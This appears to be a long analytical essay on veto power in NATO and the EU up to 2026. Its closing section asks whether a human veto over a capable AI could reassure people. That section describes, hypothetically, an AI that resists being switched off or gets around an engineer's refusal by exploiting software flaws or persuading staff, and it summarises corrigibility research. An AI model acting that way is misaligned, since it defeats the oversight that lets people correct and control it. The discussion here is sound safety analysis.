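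In 1951, when the members were deciding what powers to give the deputies who met between ministers' meetings, Portugal asked for a safeguard. According to a record published by NATO, it proposed that the deputies' decisions on vital matters take effect at once but remain provisional until ministers confirmed them. A matter would count as vital if at least three countries said so. Portugal would therefore have needed the support of two other countries even to get a decision reviewed.

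The rule also suited the United States, the strongest founder. Article 5 requires each member to help an ally that suffers an armed attack, but lets each decide how, by taking "such action as it deems necessary". American negotiators wanted this freedom because the Senate would not accept a treaty that took away Congress's power to declare war. A government that insisted on deciding for itself whether to fight was unlikely to let others outvote it on lesser questions. This fits Maggi and Morelli's argument that states choose unanimity when nobody can force outvoted states to comply.

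Some small founders set conditions, but these concerned their own territory and did not need a vote in the Council. Norway told the Soviet Union in February 1949 that it would not allow foreign bases on its soil in peacetime, and Iceland joined on the understanding that it would not have to accept foreign troops in peacetime.

### A right to be consulted

In the early 1950s, some of the smaller powers hoped that the great powers would learn new habits from regular consultation, according to a formerly secret study of political consultation by NATO staff (NATO, 1963). In 1956 the Council asked three foreign ministers, Halvard Lange of Norway, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Lester Pearson of Canada, to propose improvements.

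While the ministers were working on their report, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without consulting their allies. In the report, which the Council approved that December, the ministers wrote that a member should not adopt firm policies on matters that significantly affected the others without consulting them first, unless consultation was plainly impossible. The report also led to a new role for the Secretary General as a mediator in disputes between members.

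The report gave smaller members a standard to appeal to but no way to enforce it. Britain had stopped its attack on Egypt mainly because Washington refused to support the pound. Six years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy informed the allies of his naval blockade on the day he announced it. He also secretly promised Moscow, without asking the Turkish government, that he would remove American missiles from Turkey.

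### A say over nuclear weapons

The allies had even less control over the American nuclear weapons on their soil. West Germany expected to be the main battlefield in a war, so it had a strong interest in knowing when and where the United States would use those weapons. Washington first proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, but the plan failed in the mid-1960s. US defence secretary Robert McNamara then proposed a committee of ministers, and in December 1966 the allies created the Nuclear Planning Group.

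NATO's Nuclear Planning Group began with seven seats. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy held permanent seats, and smaller allies took turns in the other three. The allies learned about American weapons and plans and helped write guidelines, including a set in 1969 on the first use of short-range nuclear weapons. But they got no veto, and only the American president could release an American warhead. An ally could refuse to let its own aircraft carry one, but it could not stop the United States from firing a missile from a submarine.

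The Nuclear Planning Group was a voice opportunity in Grieco's sense, because the non-nuclear allies could affect plans before a crisis, when governments had time to argue. It seems to have mattered to West Germany, which signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and gave up any claim to its own nuclear weapons. American troops and pressure also contributed to that decision, so the group's effect is hard to isolate. France, which had its own weapons, never joined.

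### Turkey and the war in Iraq

In January 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, it asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey against an Iraqi attack. The plans covered surveillance aircraft, Patriot air defence missiles and protection against chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Belgium wanted to wait because they thought planning for a war would make it look inevitable. On 6 February the Secretary General, George Robertson, put the proposal under the silence procedure, and on 10 February the three governments broke silence by objecting. Turkey then asked for formal consultations under Article 4, which any member can request if it thinks its security is threatened.

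The allies settled the dispute on 16 February by moving it to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and so no veto, because it had withdrawn from NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections after the others agreed to wording that limited the decision to Turkey's defence. The objectors had delayed the decision by about a month and won some changes to its wording. The allies can no longer use the committee to avoid a French veto, because the members dissolved it in 2010, after France had rejoined most of the military structure.

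The allies never made a joint decision on whether to invade Iraq. The United States did not need one, and it attacked in March with Britain and a few other partners.

Another refusal, by Turkey's parliament, affected the invasion much more. Washington wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March the parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion short of the majority it needed. The United States accepted the result and sent its main force through Kuwait. Turkey, though much weaker, could refuse something Washington badly wanted because it controlled its own territory, and its seat in the Council played no part.

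The quarrel turned some Americans against the consensus rule. Michel wrote in *NATO Decisionmaking* in 2003 that influential Americans were asking whether the rule prevented fast and effective decisions, especially on military operations. According to FOI, some senators proposed abolishing the rule, without success.

### Finland and Sweden wait for membership

Finland and Sweden applied together to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Existing members can veto an applicant at two stages, because they must all agree to the invitation and each must then ratify the accession protocol under its own constitution. Turkey held up the applications at both stages, and Hungary delayed ratification.

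| Step | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 18 May 2022 | 18 May 2022 |
| Invitation | 29 June 2022 | 29 June 2022 |
| Vote in the Hungarian parliament | 27 March 2023 | 26 February 2024 |
| Vote in the Turkish parliament | 30 March 2023 | 23 January 2024 |
| Membership | 4 April 2023 | 7 March 2024 |

On 28 June 2022, Turkey lifted its objection to inviting Finland and Sweden to join NATO, after both countries signed a memorandum with it. They promised not to support a Kurdish militia in Syria that Turkey regards as terrorist, to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and to drop restrictions on arms exports to Turkey. Sweden also passed a stricter terrorism law. In January 2024, three days after the Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership, the American government approved the sale of F-16 fighter aircraft to Turkey for about 23 billion dollars. Members of Congress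 had been holding up the sale because of Turkey's delay in approving Sweden's membership.

Hungary's gains are harder to identify. Its government, which was also using vetoes in the EU at the time, complained that Swedish politicians had insulted Hungarian democracy. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, visited Budapest three days before the final vote, and Hungary arranged to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters.

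These delays got more out of Washington than the French one had in 2003, partly because the United States can carry out a military operation alone but cannot admit a new NATO member alone. Suppose it values an operation at 10 if NATO carries it out and at 7 if it acts alone. If an ally blocks the joint decision, the United States loses only 3, so it will not make concessions worth more than 3 to win that ally over. If it values Swedish membership at 10, it would be willing to concede as much as 10. Two allies holding out would have to share that sum, and if each demands 6, the deal fails.

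However, much of the burden fell on Sweden, a smaller country than Turkey that wanted protection from Russia. Sweden wanted a change that any member could block, as Estmark did when it needed a lower tariff on medicines.

### What members decide alone

NATO members need consensus on the alliance's operations, commands, declarations and common budgets. Those budgets come to about 0.3 per cent of members' defence spending. Each government controls the rest of its spending and its own forces, so an American president can withdraw troops from Europe without asking the Council. The president can also impose tariffs on an ally or threaten to seize part of its territory.

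The United States needs the host country's consent for its bases in Europe. Chatham House's *US intentions towards Greenland threaten NATO's future* (2026) argues that this gives European governments leverage, because American operations in the Middle East and the High North depend on those bases. European governments could, for example, refuse to refuel American ships in their ports.

### Pressure on Denmark over Greenland

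Greenland is a self-governing territory of the Kingdom of Denmark, and a defence agreement has given American forces the right to operate there since 1951. In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic pressure to acquire it. According to Global Rift's *Greenland Said Yes to America. The Arctic Contest Is Just Beginning* (2026), a poll that month found 85 per cent of Greenlanders opposed to joining the United States. In January 2026 Trump said he would do something about Greenland "whether they like it or not", and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end NATO.

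Denmark's veto in the Council was useless against these threats because Washington was not asking the alliance to decide anything. The United States could also have vetoed a joint response. Just Security's *The North Atlantic Treaty and a U.S. Attack on Denmark* explains that threats do not trigger Article 5, although Denmark could have asked for consultations under Article 4. After an attack, the other members would have had a duty to help Denmark if it asked, even if the United States blocked the Council. They might also have argued that the Council could act over an American objection, since the treaty does not require consensus, but this would have been unprecedented. The treaty has no clause for expelling a member.

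European governments instead took steps that did not need American agreement. France and Denmark announced that they were sending more forces to Greenland. According to a Guardian report cited in Enikos' *Γροιλανδία*, Denmark also sent blood supplies, and explosives to destroy runways if the Americans invaded.

Trump then threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 per cent from 1 February, rising to 25 per cent by June, until they supported an American purchase of Greenland. He withdrew the threat on 21 January, a few hours after ruling out force, and credited his talks with NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte (Brezar, 2026). But the threat had set off heavy selling on the markets the day before (Fortune, 2026). The European side had also said it would suspend approval of its trade deal with the United States (DW, 2026), and EU governments were discussing retaliation. The timing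 does not show which of these mattered most. Only Rutte's mediation came from NATO, and it was diplomacy rather than a decision of the Council.

Trump repeated his claim at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and its declaration did not mention Greenland. In the High North News opinion piece *Greenland Exposed NATO's Blind Spot*, the consultant Shay Gal argues that consensus has become a weapon for a member that coerces another. He wants the remaining allies to act through other European and regional bodies whenever that member blocks NATO.

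The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a new agreement on 22 September. The text published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It lets the United States expand its existing base at Pituffik and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, but all three parties must agree on the details. Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026) notes that the agreement has no end date. Global Rift adds that the parties can change it only by mutual consent, that forces from outside NATO can enter Greenland only if all three approve, and that an independent Greenland would have to remain in the alliance.

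The clause on further bases is ambiguous. It allows the United States to establish additional defence areas and provides for consultations to settle "implementation details based on mutual agreement". If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, with no further step after that. Denmark and Greenland can read this as a veto over any new base, while Washington can read it as a right to the base with only the details open to negotiation.

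Xinhua's *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger* (2026) quotes the Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, as saying that the Americans had "started somewhere different from where we ended up". Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said the territory's red lines had held but rebuilding trust would take time. Global Rift quotes Richard Weitz of the NATO Defense College as saying that Trump had got "pretty much everything he wanted, except formal annexation".

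Both judgements are plausible. Denmark and Greenland kept the island that Trump had demanded, but they negotiated under threat and can no longer end the arrangement alone. The unanimity requirement now also protects the United States, which can refuse any later request to reduce its rights.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 to none. Enikos reports that Rasmussen said Trump still had to notify Congress before the agreement could take effect. Rasmussen also said Washington had not yet told Copenhagen of any plans for new bases.

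### Why the rule has lasted

The rule may have survived because it reassures smaller members that even the United States has to persuade them. The Estonian Atlantic Treaty Association's *Decision-making and leadership* takes this view, holding that consensus respects each member's sovereignty and commits everyone to the result. In 1999 Washington needed Greece not to object before NATO could bomb Serbia, and it later waited almost two years for Sweden to be admitted. These cases fit Ikenberry's claim that American power was easier to accept because allies could influence how Washington used it.

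A less flattering explanation is that the United States tolerates the consensus rule because it can act without NATO. The allies invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States ran the invasion of Afghanistan under its own command. It did the same in Iraq, after a dispute among the allies. That dispute would have strained the rule far more if the allies had held a binding veto over the war itself.

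When Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's accession, the United States bargained rather than challenge the consensus rule. If the explanation above were complete, we would expect a challenge, because the United States could not admit Sweden alone. The delay may not have been harmful enough to justify a fight over the rule, especially as Sweden was already cooperating closely with NATO.

The United States also has its own use for the veto, and PBS reports that it has blocked Ukraine's application. In 2024 the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* proposed majority voting so that one member could not paralyse the alliance on Russia's behalf. Majority voting would also let the other members outvote Washington, so American governments have a reason to keep the consensus rule even when they do not want to reassure weaker allies.

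The consensus rule has probably survived more because it leaves members free to act alone than because it reassures smaller allies. It has never prevented the United States from fighting a war it had decided on. Smaller allies have gained most from the rule on matters such as membership, where Washington needed their agreement. Over Greenland, Denmark had to rely on its legal control of the territory and on what the United States stood to lose by ignoring it.

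## The EU veto from 1994 to 2026

EU members can do much less alone than the United States can without NATO. No single government can change the common tariff or borrow against the EU budget, so a member that blocks such a decision stops it for everyone. This makes an EU veto valuable, and governments have repeatedly argued over blocking rights as the Union has grown.

In March 1994 Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were about to join the EU. Britain and Spain wanted 23 votes in the Council to remain enough to block a proposal, while the other members wanted to raise the number to 27. At Ioannina in Greece, foreign ministers agreed to raise it but promised that if members with 23 to 26 votes objected, the Council would spend a reasonable time looking for a solution, much as the six had promised in the Luxembourg compromise of 1966.

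In November 1994, Norwegian voters rejected membership. Norway has since applied the EU's market rules without having a vote in the Council. Its position and the terms that EU governments are now preparing for Montenegro and later candidates directly test whether weaker states insist on a veto.

### A majority of states and of people

Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union sets the current rule for qualified majority voting. A Commission proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Proposals that come from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief need 72 per cent of the states (20 of 27).

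A blocking minority must include at least four states. Without this condition, Germany, France and Italy could defeat any proposal by themselves, because they have about 47 per cent of the population. Small states can also block a proposal if enough of them oppose it. The 13 smallest members have just under a tenth of the population, but if they all vote against a proposal, only 14 states remain to support it.

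Unanimity still applies to most foreign and security policy, to tax, to the long-term budget and to the admission of new members. Abstaining does not block a unanimous decision, whereas under qualified majority voting it has the same effect as voting against.

### Germany's gain and Poland's loss

The double majority replaced the voting weights in the Treaty of Nice, which governments negotiated in 2000. Nice gave Germany 29 votes, the same as France, Italy and Britain, although Germany had about 20 million more people than any of them. Spain and Poland each had about half of Germany's population but got 27 votes.

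The table gives approximate shares of voting power on the Banzhaf index for some of the 27 states that were members in 2007, when governments signed the Treaty of Lisbon and adopted the new rule.

| Member | Nice weights | Double majority |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| France | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Spain | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Poland | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Hungary | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Denmark | 2.2% | 2.2% |
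| Luxembourg | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Malta | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Germany gained most because its population now counts in full. The smallest states gained a little because each counts as one state, however few people it has. States in between lost, and Poland lost most.

Spain and Poland had already stopped an earlier version of the rule at a summit in December 2003. In 2007 Poland asked for weights based on the square root of each country's population, which would have narrowed Germany's lead. The other members refused but agreed to delay the change until November 2014, and any member could ask for a count under the old weights until March 2017. Poland used its veto over the treaty to get this delay, but it still agreed to give up a quarter of its voting power.

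The new rule also made it much easier to pass a law. About 2 per cent of all possible coalitions could do so under the Nice weights, compared with about 13 per cent under the double majority. A medium-sized state that wants new laws may gain from this even if its share of voting power falls, but one that mainly fears being outvoted is hurt by both the smaller share and the easier passage of laws.

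### Agreement where a vote would do

Ministers often reach agreement even when the treaties let them vote. The political scientist Dorothee Heisenberg found that they took about 81 per cent of such decisions between 1994 and 2002 without a vote against. The monitoring group VoteWatch Europe reported that about 65 per cent of decisions from 2009 to 2012 had the support of every government.

These figures do not mean that each state had an informal veto. A government that knows it will lose may support a law in return for a small change, or to avoid a public defeat. Ministers also have little reason to vote until they have won over enough states to prevent a blocking minority, and by then few objectors may be left.

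The other EU leaders' treatment of Belgium in December 2025 is better evidence of restraint. The Commission wanted to finance a loan to Ukraine from Russian central bank reserves, most of which were held at Euroclear, a financial firm in Brussels. Belgium had no veto, because a qualified majority could approve the plan, but the plan depended on a firm under its jurisdiction. Belgium feared that it would have to pay if Russia won a lawsuit, and the other leaders chose not to outvote it. They agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

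In September 2015, by contrast, the Council adopted a plan to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of the countries where they had arrived, outvoting Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none of them. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2017, and in 2020 it ruled that Hungary, Poland and Czechia had broken EU law on relocation, but by then the scheme had expired. An outvoted state's refusal to comply is close to what Maggi and Morelli's model predicts when the stakes are high.

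### The veto as a bargaining tool

EU leaders decided to borrow for Ukraine without making Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia pay for the loan. All 27 governments still had to approve one of the laws needed for it, because that law changed the EU's long-term budget. According to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto!*, a Romanian account of a Euronews report, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked the loan early in 2026, although the leaders had agreed on it in person. He did so because of a separate dispute with Kyiv over Druzhba, a pipeline that carries Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary. The EU released the loan only after Orbán lost the election in April.

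Hungary had used this method before. In December 2022 it held up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies while the other members were deciding whether to freeze €7.5 billion of its EU funds over corruption. They froze €6.3 billion instead, and Hungary let both measures through.

Estmark vetoed a steel tariff that would have hurt it, whereas Hungary was blocking a loan that would have cost it nothing. That gave Hungary a strong bargaining position, because it could wait longer than Ukraine. But the oil supply did matter to Hungary, and a small state may have few other ways to make its partners deal with such a problem.

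In June 2026, Bulgaria threatened to veto a package of sanctions against Russia. 24 часа's *11 държави от ЕС искат край на ветото във външната политика* reports that Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, objected to three names in the package: Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church; Vagit Alekperov, whom the paper describes as the owner of the oil company Lukoil; and a businessman who supplied parts for the Sofia metro. The Commission dropped Kirill and Alekperov, and Bulgaria let the package pass. Radev claimed that this policy also led to an agreement that kept oil flowing to Lukoil's refinery at Burgas. Unlike Hungary, Bulgaria objected to parts of the measure it threatened to block.

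### Ways round a veto

One way around a veto is to persuade the objector to stay away. In December 2023 Orbán opposed opening membership talks with Ukraine, but he left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the other 26 leaders approved them. Hours later he returned and blocked €50 billion in aid. Absence had the opposite effect in 1965, when France paralysed the Council by staying away. Orbán's absence let the decision through because everyone had agreed that it would.

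The treaties also let nine or more member states use EU institutions for a project that others do not want to join. This method helped to spare Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia the cost of the 2026 loan, but the loan still needed a budget law passed unanimously.

The most forceful method is to choose a legal basis that does not require unanimity. Since 2022 the EU had kept about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves frozen under sanctions that the Council had to renew unanimously every six months, so a single refusal could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the Council separately banned the return of the reserves to Russia under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. The Council cited the economic harm the war was doing to the EU. The ban passed even though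 Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

Orbán called this unlawful. His objection is serious, because the article is better known for its use in energy shortages and the pandemic, and the freeze began as foreign policy. The Council argues that releasing so much money to Russia would cause economic damage in Europe. Whoever is right, a member's veto is less secure if the others can reclassify the decision. Twenty-five governments did so here, and a small state could one day be outvoted in the same way.

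### Eleven governments ask for fewer vetoes

On 1 September 2026, news organisations published details of a letter from 11 governments to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that "we will have legitimacy but no strength" if consensus prevents common action.

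The 11 governments proposed five principles, described in *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction* (Pala, 2026). They wanted governments to cooperate sincerely, stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes, and make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a government stand aside from a decision without blocking it. Their letter also asked Kallas to explore what the treaties already allow, including more majority voting. Even where the treaties allow a majority vote on foreign policy, a government can object for vital reasons of national policy. The 11 wanted any government that does so to explain those reasons in detail.

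Sixteen members did not sign, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Cyprus, Slovenia, Croatia, Ireland and Slovakia. Only three of the 13 smallest members signed, compared with eight of the other 14. Mediafax reports that small states see the veto as a last resort for defending their interests against larger members. Interfax-Ukraine reports that some small states and Baltic countries fear losing their protection from pressure by larger partners.

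Size does not fully explain which states signed. Italy and Poland also did not sign, while Luxembourg did, just as it had supported majority voting in 1965. The press accounts describe the fears of small states in general and do not quote a reason from each government. The fear is also hard to reconcile with the Baltic states' interests in 2026, since Hungary's veto had been holding back the support for Ukraine that they wanted. They may have judged that a future majority could be more willing than they were to settle with Moscow.

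The 11 signatories could not make the change themselves. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union allows leaders to extend majority voting in foreign policy, except on military and defence matters, but only by unanimous agreement, so any one state can block the change. The signatories have about 63 per cent of the EU's population and 41 per cent of its states, so they would have fallen short even under the double majority.

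### What members want from newcomers

Even if EU governments cannot take away an existing member's veto, they may be able to limit a new member's. All 27 members must agree to close each of the 33 chapters in a candidate's negotiations and then ratify its accession treaty, according to Mondaq's *EU Enlargement Back On The Agenda*. Each member can therefore veto the terms of entry, and the candidate can only accept them or stay out.

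In this case the existing members are asking the newcomer for reassurance. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) cites a Politico report that France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that a new member could change government and then block policies, as Hungary did under Orbán. This is a commitment problem because Montenegro's current leaders cannot bind their successors, and the EU cannot expel the country once it joins.

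In June 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg circulated a paper on future accession treaties. NL Times' *Dutch-led proposal urges phased EU benefits and longer transitions for new members* (2026) reports that the Netherlands drafted it. The Benelux states, which had demanded checks on their stronger partners in 1950, were now helping two of those partners design restrictions on countries much weaker than themselves.

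The paper contained two separate ideas about votes. According to European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026), it proposed an "in-depth discussion" of temporary limits on new members' votes in areas that require unanimity, such as enlargement, foreign policy and the long-term budget. These limits would apply to every new member from its first day, regardless of its conduct. The paper also proposed a safeguard clause that the EU could use if a new member seriously backslid on democracy, the rule of law or media freedom.

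Montenegro has about 620,000 people, or 0.14 per cent of the EU's population, so it would rarely affect the result of a majority vote. Nearly all its formal power would come from the veto. A general limit on the veto would remove most of that power for years, while a safeguard clause would leave it in place unless the other members found a serious breach.

Seven members calling themselves the Friends of the Western Balkans objected. Italy led the group, which also included Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia. They rejected anything that could create a perception of "second-class" membership, according to European Western Balkans' *Seven EU countries push back against Franco-German proposal on limiting rights* (2026). The Dutch research institute Clingendael doubted that limits on voting would work, and warned in *Challenge accepted* (2026) that they might make membership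 less attractive.

### The Commission's draft

The Commission published its proposals on 6 October. The Straits Times' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members*, a Reuters report, says they would let the other members suspend a newcomer's votes during its first 15 years if it stopped adhering to the EU's values. Newcomers would otherwise keep their veto.

Leaders had scheduled a "strategic discussion" of enlargement for their summit on 15 October, but it settled little. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach in the summit's conclusions, even for Montenegro. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels took over the work.

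Earlier treaties also contained safeguards. Those for the states that joined in 2004 lasted three years, and those for Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia covered the economy, the internal market and justice. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union already allows the EU to suspend a member's votes if all the other leaders agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values. No member has lost its votes this way. While Hungary and Poland both faced the procedure, each could block such a finding against the other.

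The new clause would avoid that obstacle. Antena 3's *Prima țară care ar putea fi supusă unei perioade de probă*, citing Euronews, describes the Commission's draft. Once the EU invoked the clause, the new member would have at least two weeks to respond. The Commission could then propose measures against that member, which would take effect within two weeks unless a qualified majority of member states rejected or amended them. Some governments objected that this would give the Commission too much power, and others wanted unanimity.

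If the ordinary thresholds apply and all 27 existing members vote, the choice of rule determines how many friends Montenegro would need:

| Rule for suspending votes | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member |
| Qualified majority in favour | 13 states, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
| Commission's draft | 15 states with 65% of the population |

The seven Friends of the Western Balkans have about 22 per cent of the EU's population. Under unanimity, any one of them could protect Montenegro from a suspension. If a suspension needed a qualified majority in favour, the seven could block it only with six more states or with allies that have another 13 per cent of the population. Under the Commission's draft, they would need at least eight more states that together have another 43 per cent.

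The draft covers serious breaches of EU values and of "sincere cooperation", the duty of members to help one another carry out the treaties. Calea Europeană's *Președinția irlandeză a Consiliului UE propune reducerea la zece ani* reports that some governments oppose including sincere cooperation because it is hard to judge objectively. The September letter had cited the same principle to criticise vetoes over unrelated disputes. If blocking a decision could count as a breach, a newcomer would risk losing its veto by using it.

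Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed a ten-year probation that members could extend by five years, with any suspension requiring a qualified majority. By late November members had broadly accepted a common position based on the Irish text. But according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă*, the Commission then accepted the shorter period and returned to its own rule for triggering the clause, so Ireland was looking for another compromise. The Commission also added monitoring after accession, which Germany, France and the Netherlands had requested.

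### A treaty clause that candidates cannot negotiate

Montenegro would be the first country to join under this clause, but it has no formal role in writing it. Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) reported on 10 November that the safeguards were "non-negotiable", unlike the other chapters. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, relaying the report, wrote that candidates must accept them as written or give up on membership. An unnamed senior EU official told Euronews that safeguards had always been somewhat one-sided.

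Earlier in 2026 Montenegrin officials had said they would not accept limits on their vote, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să evite un nou „caz Ungaria”*. In November the prime minister, Milojko Spajić, said the country had no reason to worry about the safeguards. Vesti reports that he called it a success that the EU had dropped the idea of denying newcomers a veto from the start. According to Vesti, Montenegrin diplomats were also privately asking friendly governments to make the criteria for suspension as clear and objective as possible.

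Spajić's change of tone is consistent with his earlier refusal, since the limit he accepted was different and milder. But Montenegro's refusal probably did not produce the milder limit. Seven existing members, each with a veto over the accession treaty, had objected to second-class membership, and NL Times noted in June that the legality of the paper's proposals was still uncertain. Montenegro had a voice mainly because governments inside the EU argued on its behalf. Opposition politicians and civil society groups in Montenegro were less satisfied, saying that Slovenia and Croatia had not faced such conditions.

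Ukraine reacted more sharply to a proposal by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to make it an "associate member" without a vote while it negotiated full membership. President Volodymyr Zelensky called this unfair, European Pravda reports. An associate without a vote is better placed than a candidate excluded from meetings, but Ukraine could reasonably fear that the temporary status would last.

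Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has been more willing to do without a veto. He and Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, have argued for joining the single market and the Schengen travel area early without one. Moldova has pressed for faster progress on its application, and European Pravda's account of the June paper mentions no Moldovan protest. This is weak evidence that Moldova consents, because a candidate that complains may offend a government whose vote it needs.

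Some people in candidate countries want safeguards. Strahinja Subotić, a researcher at a think tank in Belgrade, argues in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) that safeguards would let the EU admit newcomers without undue delay while keeping them in check. If existing members would otherwise refuse to ratify the treaty, a candidate is better off with a conditional veto than with none.

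### Norway without a vote

Norway is not an EU member, but under the European Economic Area agreement, in force since January 1994, it adopts the EU's single-market laws in return for access to that market. Norwegian experts advise the Commission when it drafts those laws, but Norway has no vote in the Council or the European Parliament. An official Norwegian review concluded in 2012 that the country had adopted about three quarters of the EU law that applied to full members.

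If Norwegians had approved EU membership in November 1994, Norway would have had three of 90 votes in the Council and a veto wherever unanimity applied. But 52 per cent voted no. Many wanted national control of fisheries and farming, which the EEA agreement largely leaves to Norway. The prospect of a veto in Brussels did not change their minds, and they accepted less influence over market law to keep control of what they cared about more.

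Norway also has a kind of veto, since a new law enters the European Economic Area agreement only if the joint committee adopts it by consensus. If Norway refuses, the EU can suspend the related part of the agreement, and Norwegian firms may lose access to that part of the market. In 2011 the governing Labour Party decided to refuse a directive that opened postal services to competition. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, before anyone had tested how the EU would respond. The right to refuse has meant little in practice, because using it could harm Norway more than the unwanted law would.

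### The price of staying out

Let V be the value a country places on membership with a full veto, L the loss it expects from joining without one, and U the value of staying out. The country will join without a veto if V − L is at least U.

Suppose membership is worth 10 to a candidate and staying out is worth 2. The candidate will give up its veto if it expects to lose no more than 8 by doing so. If a good trade agreement raises the value of staying out to 7, it will accept a loss of at most 3. In Norway's case, a majority of voters apparently thought staying out was worth more than membership, so they would have stayed out with or without a veto.

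A candidate's expected loss is lower with a veto that can be suspended than with no veto. If L is 9, the first candidate will refuse to join without a veto, because joining would be worth 1 and staying out is worth 2. With a veto and a 10 per cent expected chance of losing it for the whole period, the expected loss is 0.9 and joining is worth 9.1. The actual loss is higher, because the country may hold back from using its veto for fear of a suspension. This additional loss grows if the grounds for suspension are vague or the Commission needs little support to impose one.

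Ukraine's position suggests how much a country can lose by staying out. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *The magnificent ten* (2026), EU membership is very likely to be essential to any peace settlement that Ukrainians would accept. A country at war may value the security of membership far above a vote on the EU budget. Montenegro needs membership less urgently, but it has spent more than a decade adapting its laws to the EU's. Its European affairs minister, Maida Gorčević, says that over 70 per cent of its citizens support joining, according to Report's *Montenegro closes 25 of 33 chapters in EU membership talks* (2026).

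The claim that weaker states join only if they get a veto is therefore too strong. Small states gave up vetoes in the 1980s, and Rama has offered to do without one to get into the single market. Grieco's hypothesis is harder to refute because it predicts only what weaker partners will seek. Montenegro has little influence, and its partners could decide most of the terms without it, but it still sought a full vote and then clear limits on when it could lose that vote, as the hypothesis predicts.

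How much Montenegro would have given up to join is still unknown, because the EU dropped the general loss of veto before the country had to choose between accepting it and staying out. By 19 November, Montenegro had provisionally closed 25 of its 33 negotiating chapters. It hopes to sign the accession treaty by June 2027 and join in 2028. All 27 members must ratify the treaty, so any one of them can block Montenegro's accession by refusing.

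## Could a human veto over a capable AI reassure people? Arguments from 2015 to 2026

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply. It reads the sensors, predicts demand and schedules repairs by itself, but it needs an engineer's consent to change the chemical dosing, spend more than a set sum or alter its own software. Each of these three decisions is a veto point, a stage at which an action needs a given party's consent to go ahead. If the engineer refuses, the water supply runs as before.

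The general proposal is that a capable AI may act in certain areas only with human consent. How much this protects people depends on what the AI could do after a refusal. If the dosing pumps respond only to a key that the engineer holds, her veto resembles Estmark's veto over the common tariff, which Norland could not change alone. If the AI can work the pumps itself and has only been told to ask first, she is in Estmark's position when Norland subsidises its own steel mills. A secure veto can also become insecure as the AI gets better at finding software flaws or persuading staff, because it may learn to work the pumps without the key.

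An AI that could override a refusal might still honour it. It may want what people want, and take the refusal as evidence that it has misjudged what they want. Or it may have other aims, but lose more by overriding people than by giving way. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it has experiences.

### A refusal as information

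In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. The best they could do was to make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

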